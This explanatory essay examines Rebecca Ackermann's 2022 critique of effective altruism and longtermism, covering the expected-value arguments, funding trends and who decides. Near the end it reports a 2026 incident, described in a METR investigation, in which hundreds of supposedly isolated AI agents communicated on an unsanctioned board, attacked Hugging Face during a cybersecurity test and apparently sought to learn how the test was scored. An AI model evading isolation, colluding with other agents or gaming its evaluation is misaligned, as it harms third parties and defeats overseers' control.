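# Rebecca Ackermann's 2022 critique of effective altruism and longtermism in MIT Technology Review

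## What did the article say, and what was effective altruism when it appeared?

"Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more than the present" is a feature article by Rebecca Ackermann, published in *MIT Technology Review* on 17 October 2022. Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy of giving, and a movement based on it, that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The movement became known for cheap, measurable health programmes in poor countries, especially malaria nets. Ackermann argued that it was turning from that work to speculative threats such as an AI takeover, and that a few wealthy people of similar background were deciding what counts as doing good. Her thesis, printed beneath the headline, is that EA is "a conservative project, consolidating decision-making among a small set of technocrats".

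Ackermann uses "conservative" to mean that EA leaves the power to decide with people who already have it, which she says "potentially" comes at the expense of what local communities would choose for themselves. The word has little to do with party here, since she also reports that the movement's best-known donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave mostly to Democrats.

Ackermann is a writer, designer and artist in San Francisco. Her author's note at the literary magazine Electric Literature lists essays for The New York Times and The LA Times, as well as short fiction. In two later articles for MIT Technology Review, she asks the same questions she had asked about EA, namely who chose the method and whether the people affected had any say. *Design thinking was supposed to fix the world* (2023) is a history of a six-step method for innovation that consultancies such as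 IDEO sold to companies, charities and governments. It follows IDEO's redesign of San Francisco's school cafeterias. The firm delivered ten recommendations after five months, but the district carried out few of them widely in the form IDEO had imagined, and Ackermann credits the best results to the district's own staff and students. *Your boss is watching* (2025) is about employers who log keystrokes, location and pace of work, and use algorithms to evaluate their workers.

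### Where effective altruism came from

Ackermann gives EA three parents: applied ethics, speculative technology and philanthropy.

Effective altruism's ethics came largely from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance makes no moral difference. He reasoned that if you ought to save a neighbour's child, you also ought to save a stranger's child ten thousand miles away when you can. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, built on this idea by launching Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade people to pledge a tenth of their income (Naina Bajekal, *Want to Do More Good?*, Time, 2022). MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2011, and the Centre for Effective Altruism followed in 2012 as an umbrella organisation for both.

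Effective altruism's calculations came from philanthropy. GiveWell, which started in New York in 2007, evaluates charities by what they achieve per dollar. The Against Malaria Foundation is the standard example of a charity that does well by this measure, because a net costs very little and can prevent a death. Ackermann cites GiveWell's calculation that the more than $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medication in 2021 saved over 36,000 lives, which works out at roughly $5,200 a life. By that reasoning, money given to the local food bank, or to the hospital that treated one's father, could have done more good elsewhere. Effective altruists choose between problems by asking how much good could come of working on each one, how solvable it is, and how far other donors have overlooked it.

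The same reasoning applies to jobs. Earning to give means choosing a high-paying career in order to donate much of the income. The best-known example is Bankman-Fried, who was an undergraduate at MIT when MacAskill suggested the idea to him in 2012. He later founded the exchange FTX with the stated purpose of giving away 99% of what he made.

Ackermann traces EA's technological origins, the least familiar of its roots, to early research on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. She counts the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's studies of threats to humanity, along with Singer's work, among its philosophical origins. EA took two of its terms from this research. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. AI alignment is work to make AI systems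 act as people intend, including systems more capable than people.

Longtermism ties the parents together. It is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and MacAskill's case for it has three premises:

- Future people count morally, as much as people alive now.
- There could be very many of them, since humanity may last for a very long time.
- People today can affect how those lives go, and whether they happen at all.

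The first premise extends Singer's point about distance from space to time. In an example that appears in Axios' *Effective altruism* (2022), MacAskill argues that if you could prevent a genocide a thousand years from now, the fact that its victims do not exist yet would be no excuse for doing nothing. Together, the three premises imply that existential risks are enormously important, because extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent the existence of everyone who might have come after.

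Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key priority, ahead of all others. Ackermann's definition differs from both. She describes longtermism as the belief that unlikely but existential threats, such as an AI revolt or biological warfare, are humanity's most pressing problems. Someone could accept all three of MacAskill's premises without believing this, because they think that poverty is more pressing or that the threats are quite likely.

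### The movement in 2022

EA was still small in numbers but had become rich very quickly. In August 2022 Bajekal counted more than 200 chapters around the world and more than 7,000 people who had signed the giving pledge, and expected about 6,000 people to attend that year's conferences. EA-aligned foundations distributed over $600 million in publicly listed grants in 2021, roughly four times what they gave five years earlier, though this was only 0.1% of American giving. The Centre for Effective Altruism, whose dozen or so early workers had eaten bread and hummus in a rented basement, now had an annual budget of $28 million.

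Most of the new money came from two fortunes, Bankman-Fried's and that of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The two men's wealth totaled over $26 billion, more than the endowments of the Ford and Rockefeller foundations together. Moskovitz and Tuna were the main funders of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which granted more than $440 million in 2021, with a larger share still going to global health than to longtermist work. Ackermann cites an 80,000 Hours estimate that donors committed $46 billion to EA causes between 2015 and 2021. Because commitments are only promises, the $600 million is a better guide to what the movement could spend in a year.

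Bankman-Fried's money was arriving fastest. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) introduced a new longtermist grant-maker in February, with MacAskill on its team of four. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could "in principle" deploy up to $1 billion. By June it had made 262 grants and investments, which Bajekal put at more than $130 million, mostly for longtermist causes. Ackermann's examples of recipients include a Brown academic who studies long-term economic growth, a Cornell academic who works on AI alignment, and a group doing legal research on AI and biosecurity. She reports that Bankman-Fried planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year.

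MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out on 16 August. Time put the movement on its cover, and MacAskill summarised his argument for the BBC and The New York Times. Axios judged nearly all of the coverage positive, even though longtermism was highly controversial among philanthropists. *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism*, Gideon Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker profile (2022), was a partial exception. Its standfirst asked whether MacAskill's followers had seen humanity's threats clearly or lost their way. Lewis-Kraus also remarked drily that a group of moral philosophers and computer scientists had concluded that humanity's best guardians were moral philosophers and computer scientists. Ackermann made much the same point, less affectionately, in October.

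The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) dates the turn in public opinion against effective altruism to mid-November 2022, when FTX declared bankruptcy, so Ackermann wrote her critique while opinion was still favourable and before she could cite the scandal.

### How Ackermann builds her case

Ackermann interviewed six people for MIT Technology Review:

- David Callahan, founder and editor of Inside Philanthropy
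- Farhad Ebrahimi, president of the Chorus Foundation, which mainly funds American groups working on climate change
- Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute
- Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk
- Julia Wise, community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism and a GiveWell board member
- Vanessa Daniel, founder of Groundswell, a large funder of the American reproductive justice movement

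Only Wise speaks for the movement, although Ackermann notes that Kemp is a longtermist by some definitions. For MacAskill and Bankman-Fried, the two people she discusses most, Ackermann relies on MacAskill's book and interviews they had given elsewhere.

Ackermann opens with Carrick Flynn, a longtermist who had just lost a congressional primary in Oregon despite $11 million of support from a committee that Bankman-Fried set up. She then explains EA, and most of her praise comes here. Callahan calls the movement an "overdue, much-needed counterweight" to elite philanthropy, which he considers very inefficient, and says it offers donors a ready-made method for giving based on data. Ackermann agrees that EA's attention to measurement brought rigour to a field where big donors had long escaped accountability. She repeats GiveWell's estimate of lives saved without disputing it.

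Ackermann's doubts begin with how giving is structured. American tax law encourages the very rich to set up and control their own charitable ventures, which reduces public revenue and accountability, and EA organisations enjoy the same advantages. Longtermism makes accountability harder still. A charity can count the bed nets it hands out and researchers can estimate the deaths prevented, but it is much less clear what would show that a grant for AI alignment had worked. The Future Fund acknowledged on its website that many of its bets would fail, but Ackermann points out that it did not establish there what success would look like.

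The middle of the article collects the criticism, starting with objections older than longtermism. Ackermann cites the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 review of MacAskill's first book, which charges that EA flatters the "benevolent capitalist". Ebrahimi goes further, because he believes people make huge fortunes only at the expense of others. He would rather fund communities to build economic power and define their own priorities than pay for interventions that a donor has picked. Ackermann expects effective altruists to reply that they must fund whatever does the most demonstrable good. She quotes MacAskill asking in 2018 for an argument that opposing inequality in some particular way would be the best thing to do.

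Gebru criticises the hope of gathering all the data and computing the single best thing to do. It reminds her of mistakes that people in machine learning have learned to avoid, where narrow data produce a biased model. Ackermann sees a similar problem in charity, where a narrow definition of success favours groups that share EA's values and penalises those whose slow or complicated work does not fit its calculations. She also gives an example in which the calculations themselves look unreliable. GiveWell had put deworming, the distribution of drugs against parasitic infections, among its top causes partly because of a 2004 study that other researchers have disputed or failed to replicate, yet it still directed more than $12 million to deworming charities in 2022.

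Kemp applies the criticism to longtermism. In 2021, he and his colleague Carla Zoe Cremer circulated a preprint, "Democratizing Risk", which criticised the community for concentrating on a "techno-utopian approach" that assumes maximum technological development is good. Kemp attributes this focus to funding. He argues that a small number of funders who share a particular ideology select ideas that suit it, perhaps without noticing, and that researchers who want to advance learn to use its language.

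Concern for future generations is an old idea, and Ackermann objects to what EA made of it, not to the concern itself. Kemp points to legal and economic scholars who worked on fairness between generations from the 1960s to the 1980s, focusing on the environment. Ackermann adds the Native American "seventh generation principle", by which each generation considers those before and after it. In her reading, MacAskill treats history as a march of progress to be protected, and his movement ranks climate change low on its list of technological dangers because it probably would not kill everyone. Gebru finds it "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking) while people are starving.

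Ackermann then returns to how EA tries to correct itself. Wise tells her that the movement needs many kinds of talent and cannot solve such large problems with only a small segment of people. GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism both keep public pages titled "Our Mistakes". The centre had run a contest for critiques that June, and the Future Fund had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical perspectives on AI. The movement also had a mentorship programme for women and nonbinary people. Ackermann considers the diversity efforts limited and suspects they may have come too late.

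The last part of the article is about politics. Callahan says there is no easy metric for gaining political power. Daniel credits the result of the 2020 election to slow organising by Black women, communities of colour and some poor white communities, and objects to the idea that only rich, white, male-led groups use evidence. Ackermann ends by doubting that EA's messages will reach voters who are worried about housing and food.

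### Two charges

Ackermann combines two complaints. The first is that EA is shifting money and talent away from people who suffer now and towards threats that may never arrive. The second is that a small, wealthy, mostly white and male group decides what doing good means for people it has not consulted.

The complaints about priorities and authority can each apply without the other. If the same donors gave every dollar to malaria nets, the complaint about priorities would disappear but the one about authority would remain. Ebrahimi's objection applies to malaria nets as much as to AI alignment. If an elected assembly in a poor country voted to spend heavily on preventing engineered pandemics, Ackermann could still think the choice mistaken, but she could hardly blame a clique of technocrats for it.

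Ackermann links the two through a suspicion about how longtermists arrived at their priorities. She writes that the threats on their list "just happen to align" with the research interests of many of EA's founders, and Kemp's description of the funders offers a possible explanation. If he is right, outsiders have a reason to distrust how the movement chose its priorities, but they would still need evidence about AI and pandemics to know whether those priorities are wrong.

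## Does longtermism neglect people alive today for unlikely threats?

In her MIT Technology Review article, Ackermann criticizes an argument about priorities that starts from MacAskill's premises about future people. According to this argument, if every life counts equally and most lives are still to come, a small cut in the risk of extinction can do more good than relieving a great deal of suffering now, so money should go to preventing extinction instead of helping the living. Ackermann objects that such calculations "flatten lives into single units of value", and she adds that money is already going to preventing extinction. Where donors send their money is a separate question, since most of it could still be helping the living even if the argument were sound.

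### What $100 buys

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill compare options by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Their benchmark is malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives.

For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the next century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Since $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, it buys a reduction of one in a trillion.

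What that is worth depends on how many people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and conscious software. Their most cautious estimate is 10¹⁴, or ten billion people a century for a million years, all on Earth. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁴ people is worth 100 lives, which is 4,000 times what the nets achieve. They do the same sum for asteroids and pandemics:

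| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the most cautious estimate, bed nets do far more good per dollar than asteroid detection and slightly more than pandemic preparation. Only AI safety still does better than nets, and its estimate is the least well supported, since Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety work achieves per dollar. But the estimate leaves a lot of room for error. Even with 10¹⁴ future people, AI safety would match nets if $1 billion prevented only one in 400,000 AI catastrophes.

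Like longtermists, GiveWell treats lives as equal units when it calculates a cost per life saved, so anyone who rejects the practice also loses the usual argument for malaria nets. Counting people who never come into existence as a loss is more controversial. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, extinction is bad for those who die but not for those who are never born. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could also make the future worse without causing extinction. For example, a dictator might use it to entrench an ideology for as long as civilisation lasts, and a great many people would then exist and live badly.

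### Tiny probabilities and unpredictable effects

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if you take it, the thousand people will almost certainly die and you will save no one. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it requires gambles like this, and Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

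They reply that the alternatives have problems too. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles, each with a much bigger prize than the one before and a slightly lower chance of winning it. Anyone who prefers the safe, modest benefit at the start to the near-hopeless gamble at the end must at some point turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.

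Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the relevant probabilities are so small. Wearing a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride guards against a risk of death of about one in a million, and nobody calls that fanatical. By their figures, spending a billion dollars on AI safety would have a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. This reply works well for governments and billionaires, but less well for someone giving $10,000, who lowers the risk by only one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill concede that people take few everyday precautions against odds that small.

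The other main objection is that nobody can predict what will help the far future. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity by force and overlooked the value of science. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that we can only decide on the information we have, and that some outcomes are easier to reason about because they last. Extinction is permanent, so a charity that prevents it does lasting good without having to forecast politics a thousand years from now.

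This answer is convincing for asteroids but less so for AI, where safety research might make systems more useful and so speed up their development. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to assume that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They may be right, but their calculation requires much more than slightly favourable odds. They list the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in their case, along with fanaticism and this kind of cluelessness.

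### How accurate is Ackermann's account?

Ackermann's summary fits this 2021 paper better than the book she was responding to. MacAskill said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the book defends only the weaker view, not strong longtermism.

Her word "unlikely" also needs qualifying. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and attributed more than half of that risk to AI. Greaves and MacAskill cite expert estimates of 1–10% for AI alone, including a median of 5% in a survey of 352 AI researchers. A one-in-six event is still unlikely in the ordinary sense, but people insure their houses against much smaller risks. These figures are personal judgements, and Ackermann could have argued that they are far too high, but she offers no estimate of her own.

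Ackermann is wrong that longtermism sees history as "a forward march toward inevitable progress". In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was contingent on particular campaigners, and that slavery could have lasted into the industrial age. That is why he thinks today's choices matter so much. Ackermann herself reports his fear that despots could lock in the wrong values, which they couldn't do if progress were inevitable.

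Her point about older traditions is correct, but it weakens the case for longtermism less than she suggests. MacAskill doesn't claim to have invented concern for future generations, and he cites the seventh generation principle in the book's first chapter. If many cultures have taught people to care about their distant descendants, the idea looks less like an eccentricity of rich technologists. Longtermism differs from these traditions in its arithmetic. Seven generations is about two centuries, and a duty to them need not grow with their number. Greaves and MacAskill's calculation depends mostly on how many people could live in the future.

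### Climate change

Ackermann is right that longtermists rank climate change low because it probably won't kill everyone. MacAskill considers it an existential threat only if it becomes extreme enough to end agriculture.

That "everyone" makes a large difference to the arithmetic. With 10¹⁴ people still to come, a disaster that killed 100 million but let civilisation recover would take a millionth as many lives as extinction. Ackermann objects that the survivors would be those with the money to escape, while the poor are already suffering. Someone who finds a millionfold difference intolerable has a reason to reject this way of adding up lives, whatever the probability of extinction.

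Kemp goes further and says that longtermists "hijacked" the idea of fairness between generations and dropped its environmental priorities. None of the three worked examples in Greaves and MacAskill's paper is environmental, which supports him. But Greaves and MacAskill also use climate change to defend their view. They point out that almost all of its expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, so anyone who thinks governments must act on it already accepts that we can have obligations to unborn people. MacAskill's book also recommends clean-energy innovation. Longtermist ethics still includes environmental concerns, though longtermists give them low priority when deciding what to fund.

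### Does it matter that AI researchers chose AI?

Gebru, an AI researcher, objects to how people came to prioritize artificial general intelligence. Choosing it as the way to do the most good seems to her like a justification for thinking about science fiction instead of real people and current injustices.

If a dentist announced that tooth decay is the world's most important problem, you would be right to give that opinion less weight than that of someone with no stake in the answer, and to check the reasoning more carefully. But you could not conclude that tooth decay is unimportant without looking at how much harm it does and what it costs to prevent.

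Greaves and MacAskill use the same kind of suspicion. If someone claimed that malaria nets, which donors chose for their near-term benefits, were also the best way to improve the far future, they would regard this as a "surprising and suspicious convergence", a phrase they borrow from another writer. They treat this as a reason to think the claim unlikely, but not as proof that it is false.

The suspicion fits some people better than others. MIRI's founders were thinking about AI before effective altruism existed. By contrast, Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he spent most of his time there on global health and initially doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He took it more seriously as AI repeatedly progressed faster than he expected. Berger had no AI research career to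 justify, although Kemp would add that funders can shape what the people around them believe.

### Has the money left the living?

Ackermann reports that Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million to risks from advanced AI since its founding. This figure weakens her case when compared with GiveWell's $187 million for malaria in 2021, a comparison she doesn't make. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, so its average was under $40 million a year, about a fifth of GiveWell's malaria total.

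The comparison leaves out the FTX Future Fund's grants and Open Philanthropy's spending on biosecurity, among other things. The average also hides a rising trend. The donors behind the two figures overlap. Open Philanthropy began as a project within GiveWell and has supported GiveWell's work ever since, so the malaria total probably includes some of Open Philanthropy's money. That total also includes donations from people who may never have heard of longtermism.

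More recent figures come from the two organisations themselves. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) covers AI and biosecurity, and its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) covers its other work. GiveWell (2026) published its total for 2025, and its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives its forecast for this year.

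| Grants | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: AI safety and security | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Coefficient Giving: biosecurity | $65 million | over $150 million by early September |
| Coefficient Giving: global health and wellbeing, including farm animals | over $400 million | no total yet |
| GiveWell: all grants | $418 million | likely to approach or exceed $1 billion |

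The rows overlap because Coefficient Giving funds many of GiveWell's grants. Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion in 2025, but the parts it has published add up to less, so outsiders can't calculate exact shares.

Funding for AI has grown fastest, so Ackermann was right about the direction. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to it in 2024, and this year's total will be about six times as large. But funding for global health has also grown quickly. On 30 November, Coefficient Giving's Otis Reid announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) that the organization's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028 now total $4.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria. Most of these grants have not been made yet; by Reid's count, Coefficient Giving had made about $373 million of them so far this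 year.

Some of this health money is coming sooner, partly because of AI. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says the main reason is an expected rise in future donations, which depends on "extremely volatile assets". A secondary reason is that AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for aid later. Coefficient Giving has also promised to donate any shares it acquires in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

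So funding for people alive today has not fallen, at least in absolute terms. Ackermann's complaint is stronger when it is about what else donors could have funded. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the $427 million it directed in its 2025 reporting year will save 86,000 lives, or one for about every $5,000. At that rate, the $1 billion going to AI safety this year could have saved about 200,000 people. The true number would be lower, since the cheapest opportunities run out first, and GiveWell has already relaxed its standard for cost-effectiveness this year. But it is still a very large number of lives to give up because of a risk that nobody can measure.

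### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Future threats can crowd out present ones by taking attention as well as money. Many critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased algorithms and deepfake pornography. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into causal steps and questions each one. For example, talk of existential risk might have increased hype and investment in AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry.

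Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated both kinds of risk on several measures, including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter.

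The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, participants who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the larger third study, where every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

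This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. We can infer little from it about the effects of years of coverage, and even less about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. People can worry about two problems at once without worrying less about either, but money a foundation spends on one problem is not available for the other.

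### Is AI risk still far off?

Six weeks before ChatGPT came out, Ackermann described longtermists' concerns as "far-off threats" and "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction". Four years on, it is hard to defend calling all AI risk "far-off", though people still disagree about how close the worst outcomes are.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by an international group of experts, judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to escape human control but were getting better at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated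 on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The incident was a real loss of control over a large group of AI agents, with Hugging Face as the victim, though it was not an attempt to take over the world.

Experts worry about a range of near-term dangers from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on which three areas of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% chose them, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Some of these concerns are close to Ackermann's.

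Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the most dramatic forecasts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They propose reforming institutions and making society more resilient. Their disagreement with those forecasts is much narrower than the one in Ackermann's article, because neither side thinks AI can be left to future generations.

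The case for AI safety depends less on longtermism if the danger is near. An AI catastrophe in the 2030s could kill people alive today, including those whom malaria nets protect. A catastrophe in the 2200s would kill nobody alive now, so only someone who gives great weight to future people would spend much on preventing it today.

We can redo Greaves and MacAskill's calculation for only the eight billion people alive today, supposing that the catastrophe comes soon and kills everyone. Spending $1 billion to reduce the risk by 0.001% would then save 80,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $12,500. Malaria nets are more cost-effective, at $4,000 per life saved. But the reduction would still be well worth the money for a government. In an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), MacAskill noted that the US government values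 preventing one American death at around $10 million. At that rate, the same reduction would be worth some $34 billion, counting only American lives.

For AI safety to match the nets without counting future people, the chance of catastrophe would have to be about 0.3% instead of 0.1%. Most of the expert estimates that Greaves and MacAskill cite are well above that. Their assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes is less certain. They guessed this in 2021, when they estimated that Open Philanthropy spent under $30 million a year on AI. Its successor is now spending over $1 billion, so the next billion probably achieves less. Donors also still have no count of catastrophes prevented to compare with GiveWell's count of lives saved.

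## Who decides where the money goes, and is that a fair objection?

Ackermann calls effective altruism conservative because a handful of donors and their advisers decide where the money goes, however well they choose. The label would surprise most effective altruists. In a 2024 survey of them, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5% on the right. Bankman-Fried's public donations went mainly to Democrats, as Ackermann's article notes, although he said after FTX collapsed that he had secretly given about as much to Republicans.

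Several academic critics use the word "conservative" as she does. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) cites scholars who find EA conservative because it relies on individual donations instead of political action to change institutions. A movement full of left-wing voters can still be conservative in this sense if its work leaves rich people in charge of the money.

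### Should donors choose for other people?

Farhad Ebrahimi, the foundation president Ackermann interviewed, objects to both how donors get their fortunes and how they use them. He thinks people become very rich only at the expense of others.

MacAskill takes a version of this seriously. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), a podcast interview, he called it the most compelling way the theory behind EA could be wrong. On many moral views, someone who got rich by stealing a million dollars should give it back, rather than work out how to do the most good with it. People in rich countries may be in a similar position, since some of their inherited wealth comes from colonialism. MacAskill answers that the original victims are no longer alive, so a safe way to make amends is to help the people who are worst off now. Health programmes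 and cash transfers do that without much paternalism. He adds that gambling with the future of civilisation is itself an injustice.

This answer is reasonable for old wrongs but poor for recent ones, whose victims are alive and identifiable. If a founder got rich by cheating customers, MacAskill's own analogy suggests that the founder should repay them, even if the same money would save more lives in Malawi.

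Ebrahimi also objects that a donor who picks the solution behaves like a "benevolent dictator". His Chorus Foundation supports groups, many of them led by people of colour, that are trying to shift economic and political power to the communities most affected by climate change. The foundation will consider itself successful when it has given away all its money.

Effective altruists replied that every donor chooses. Ebrahimi had already chosen climate change as the cause, and mostly groups in one of the world's richest countries as the recipients, before any grantee set a priority. Donors come closest to letting recipients decide when they give cash, but someone still decides who gets it.

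The reply is correct, but some donors give up much more control than others. Donors give up the most with cash transfers, which effective altruists have mostly passed over. GiveWell uses cash transfers as a benchmark and looks for programmes that it estimates do several times as much good per dollar. Anyone who prefers malaria nets on those grounds has judged that saving more lives matters more than letting recipients choose. That judgement is easy to defend, partly because nets also protect the neighbours of the people who sleep under them, but the donor still makes it for the family.

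In 2018, MacAskill demanded an argument that opposing inequality would do the most good, which is a fair but limited demand. He also denies that the movement ignores systemic change. In The Politic's *An Interview with William MacAskill, Founding Member of Effective Altruism*, he points to Open Philanthropy's grants for immigration and criminal justice reform, and to campaigns that, for a few million dollars, got the top 50 American fast-food chains and retailers to promise to go cage-free.

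Effective altruists fund AI safety without hard evidence of what a dollar achieves, so they can't reject grassroots organising just because nobody has measured its effects. They would have to argue that it is less likely to work than AI safety, or that less is at stake.

### Does it matter who effective altruists are?

Ackermann reports that the movement was 71% male and 76% white. She credits the figures to the Centre for Effective Altruism, but they appear in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which had 2,166 valid responses. In the 2024 survey, the figures were 69% and 75%. The share of white respondents has fallen by more than one percentage point, because the 2024 survey's own series gives 81.5% for 2020, not 76%. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the whole movement.

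Effective altruists are fairly similar in race to the populations of Britain and the United States, where most of them live, but very different from the people who receive the bed nets they fund. They are also unusually well educated. Of those who named a university in 2024, almost 80% had attended one of the world's top 200.

None of this makes their conclusions false. Cremer and Kemp want the study of existential risk to become much more diverse, but they concede in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". They worry about mistakes that nobody in a uniform group would notice. They cite a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group whose members are individually better.

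That result is about different ways of thinking, and people from different backgrounds don't necessarily think differently. A group with equal numbers of men and women could still consist entirely of analytic philosophers, who, according to Cremer and Kemp, dominate the top of the field. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the movement needs both kinds of diversity, for different reasons. He wants racial and gender diversity partly because newcomers who see nobody like themselves may feel unwelcome.

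The background of the people doing the calculations matters more for some questions than for others. How many deaths a bed net prevents doesn't depend on who is counting. But a charity evaluator that compares bed nets with cash also has to decide how much a child's life is worth relative to a rise in a family's income, and people disagree about that.

In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight, with funding from GiveWell, put such questions to about 2,000 people in poor parts of Ghana and Kenya. The respondents placed a higher value on saving lives, especially those of young children, than GiveWell's staff had. GiveWell then changed its weights. This supports Ackermann's suspicion that a narrow group's values can skew the results, but it also weakens her conclusion, because their answers gave GiveWell more reason to fund malaria nets.

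### Do funders select the ideas they like?

*Democratising Risk* mainly criticises what Cremer and Kemp call the techno-utopian approach. This approach combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total well-being, and transhumanism, which sees value in humans becoming something more than human. All three are minority views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are only a fraction of those.

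Cremer and Kemp argue that these values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, that would fall into the same category as dying out in a nuclear war, which few people would accept. Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments could use such thinking to justify extreme measures. Bostrom has discussed worldwide real-time surveillance as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation.

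The paper lists the field's funders, including Open Philanthropy, which gave more than $14 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked. It says only that the techno-utopian worldview "appears to resonate with key funders". Kemp went further when he told Ackermann that funders select for the ideas they like.

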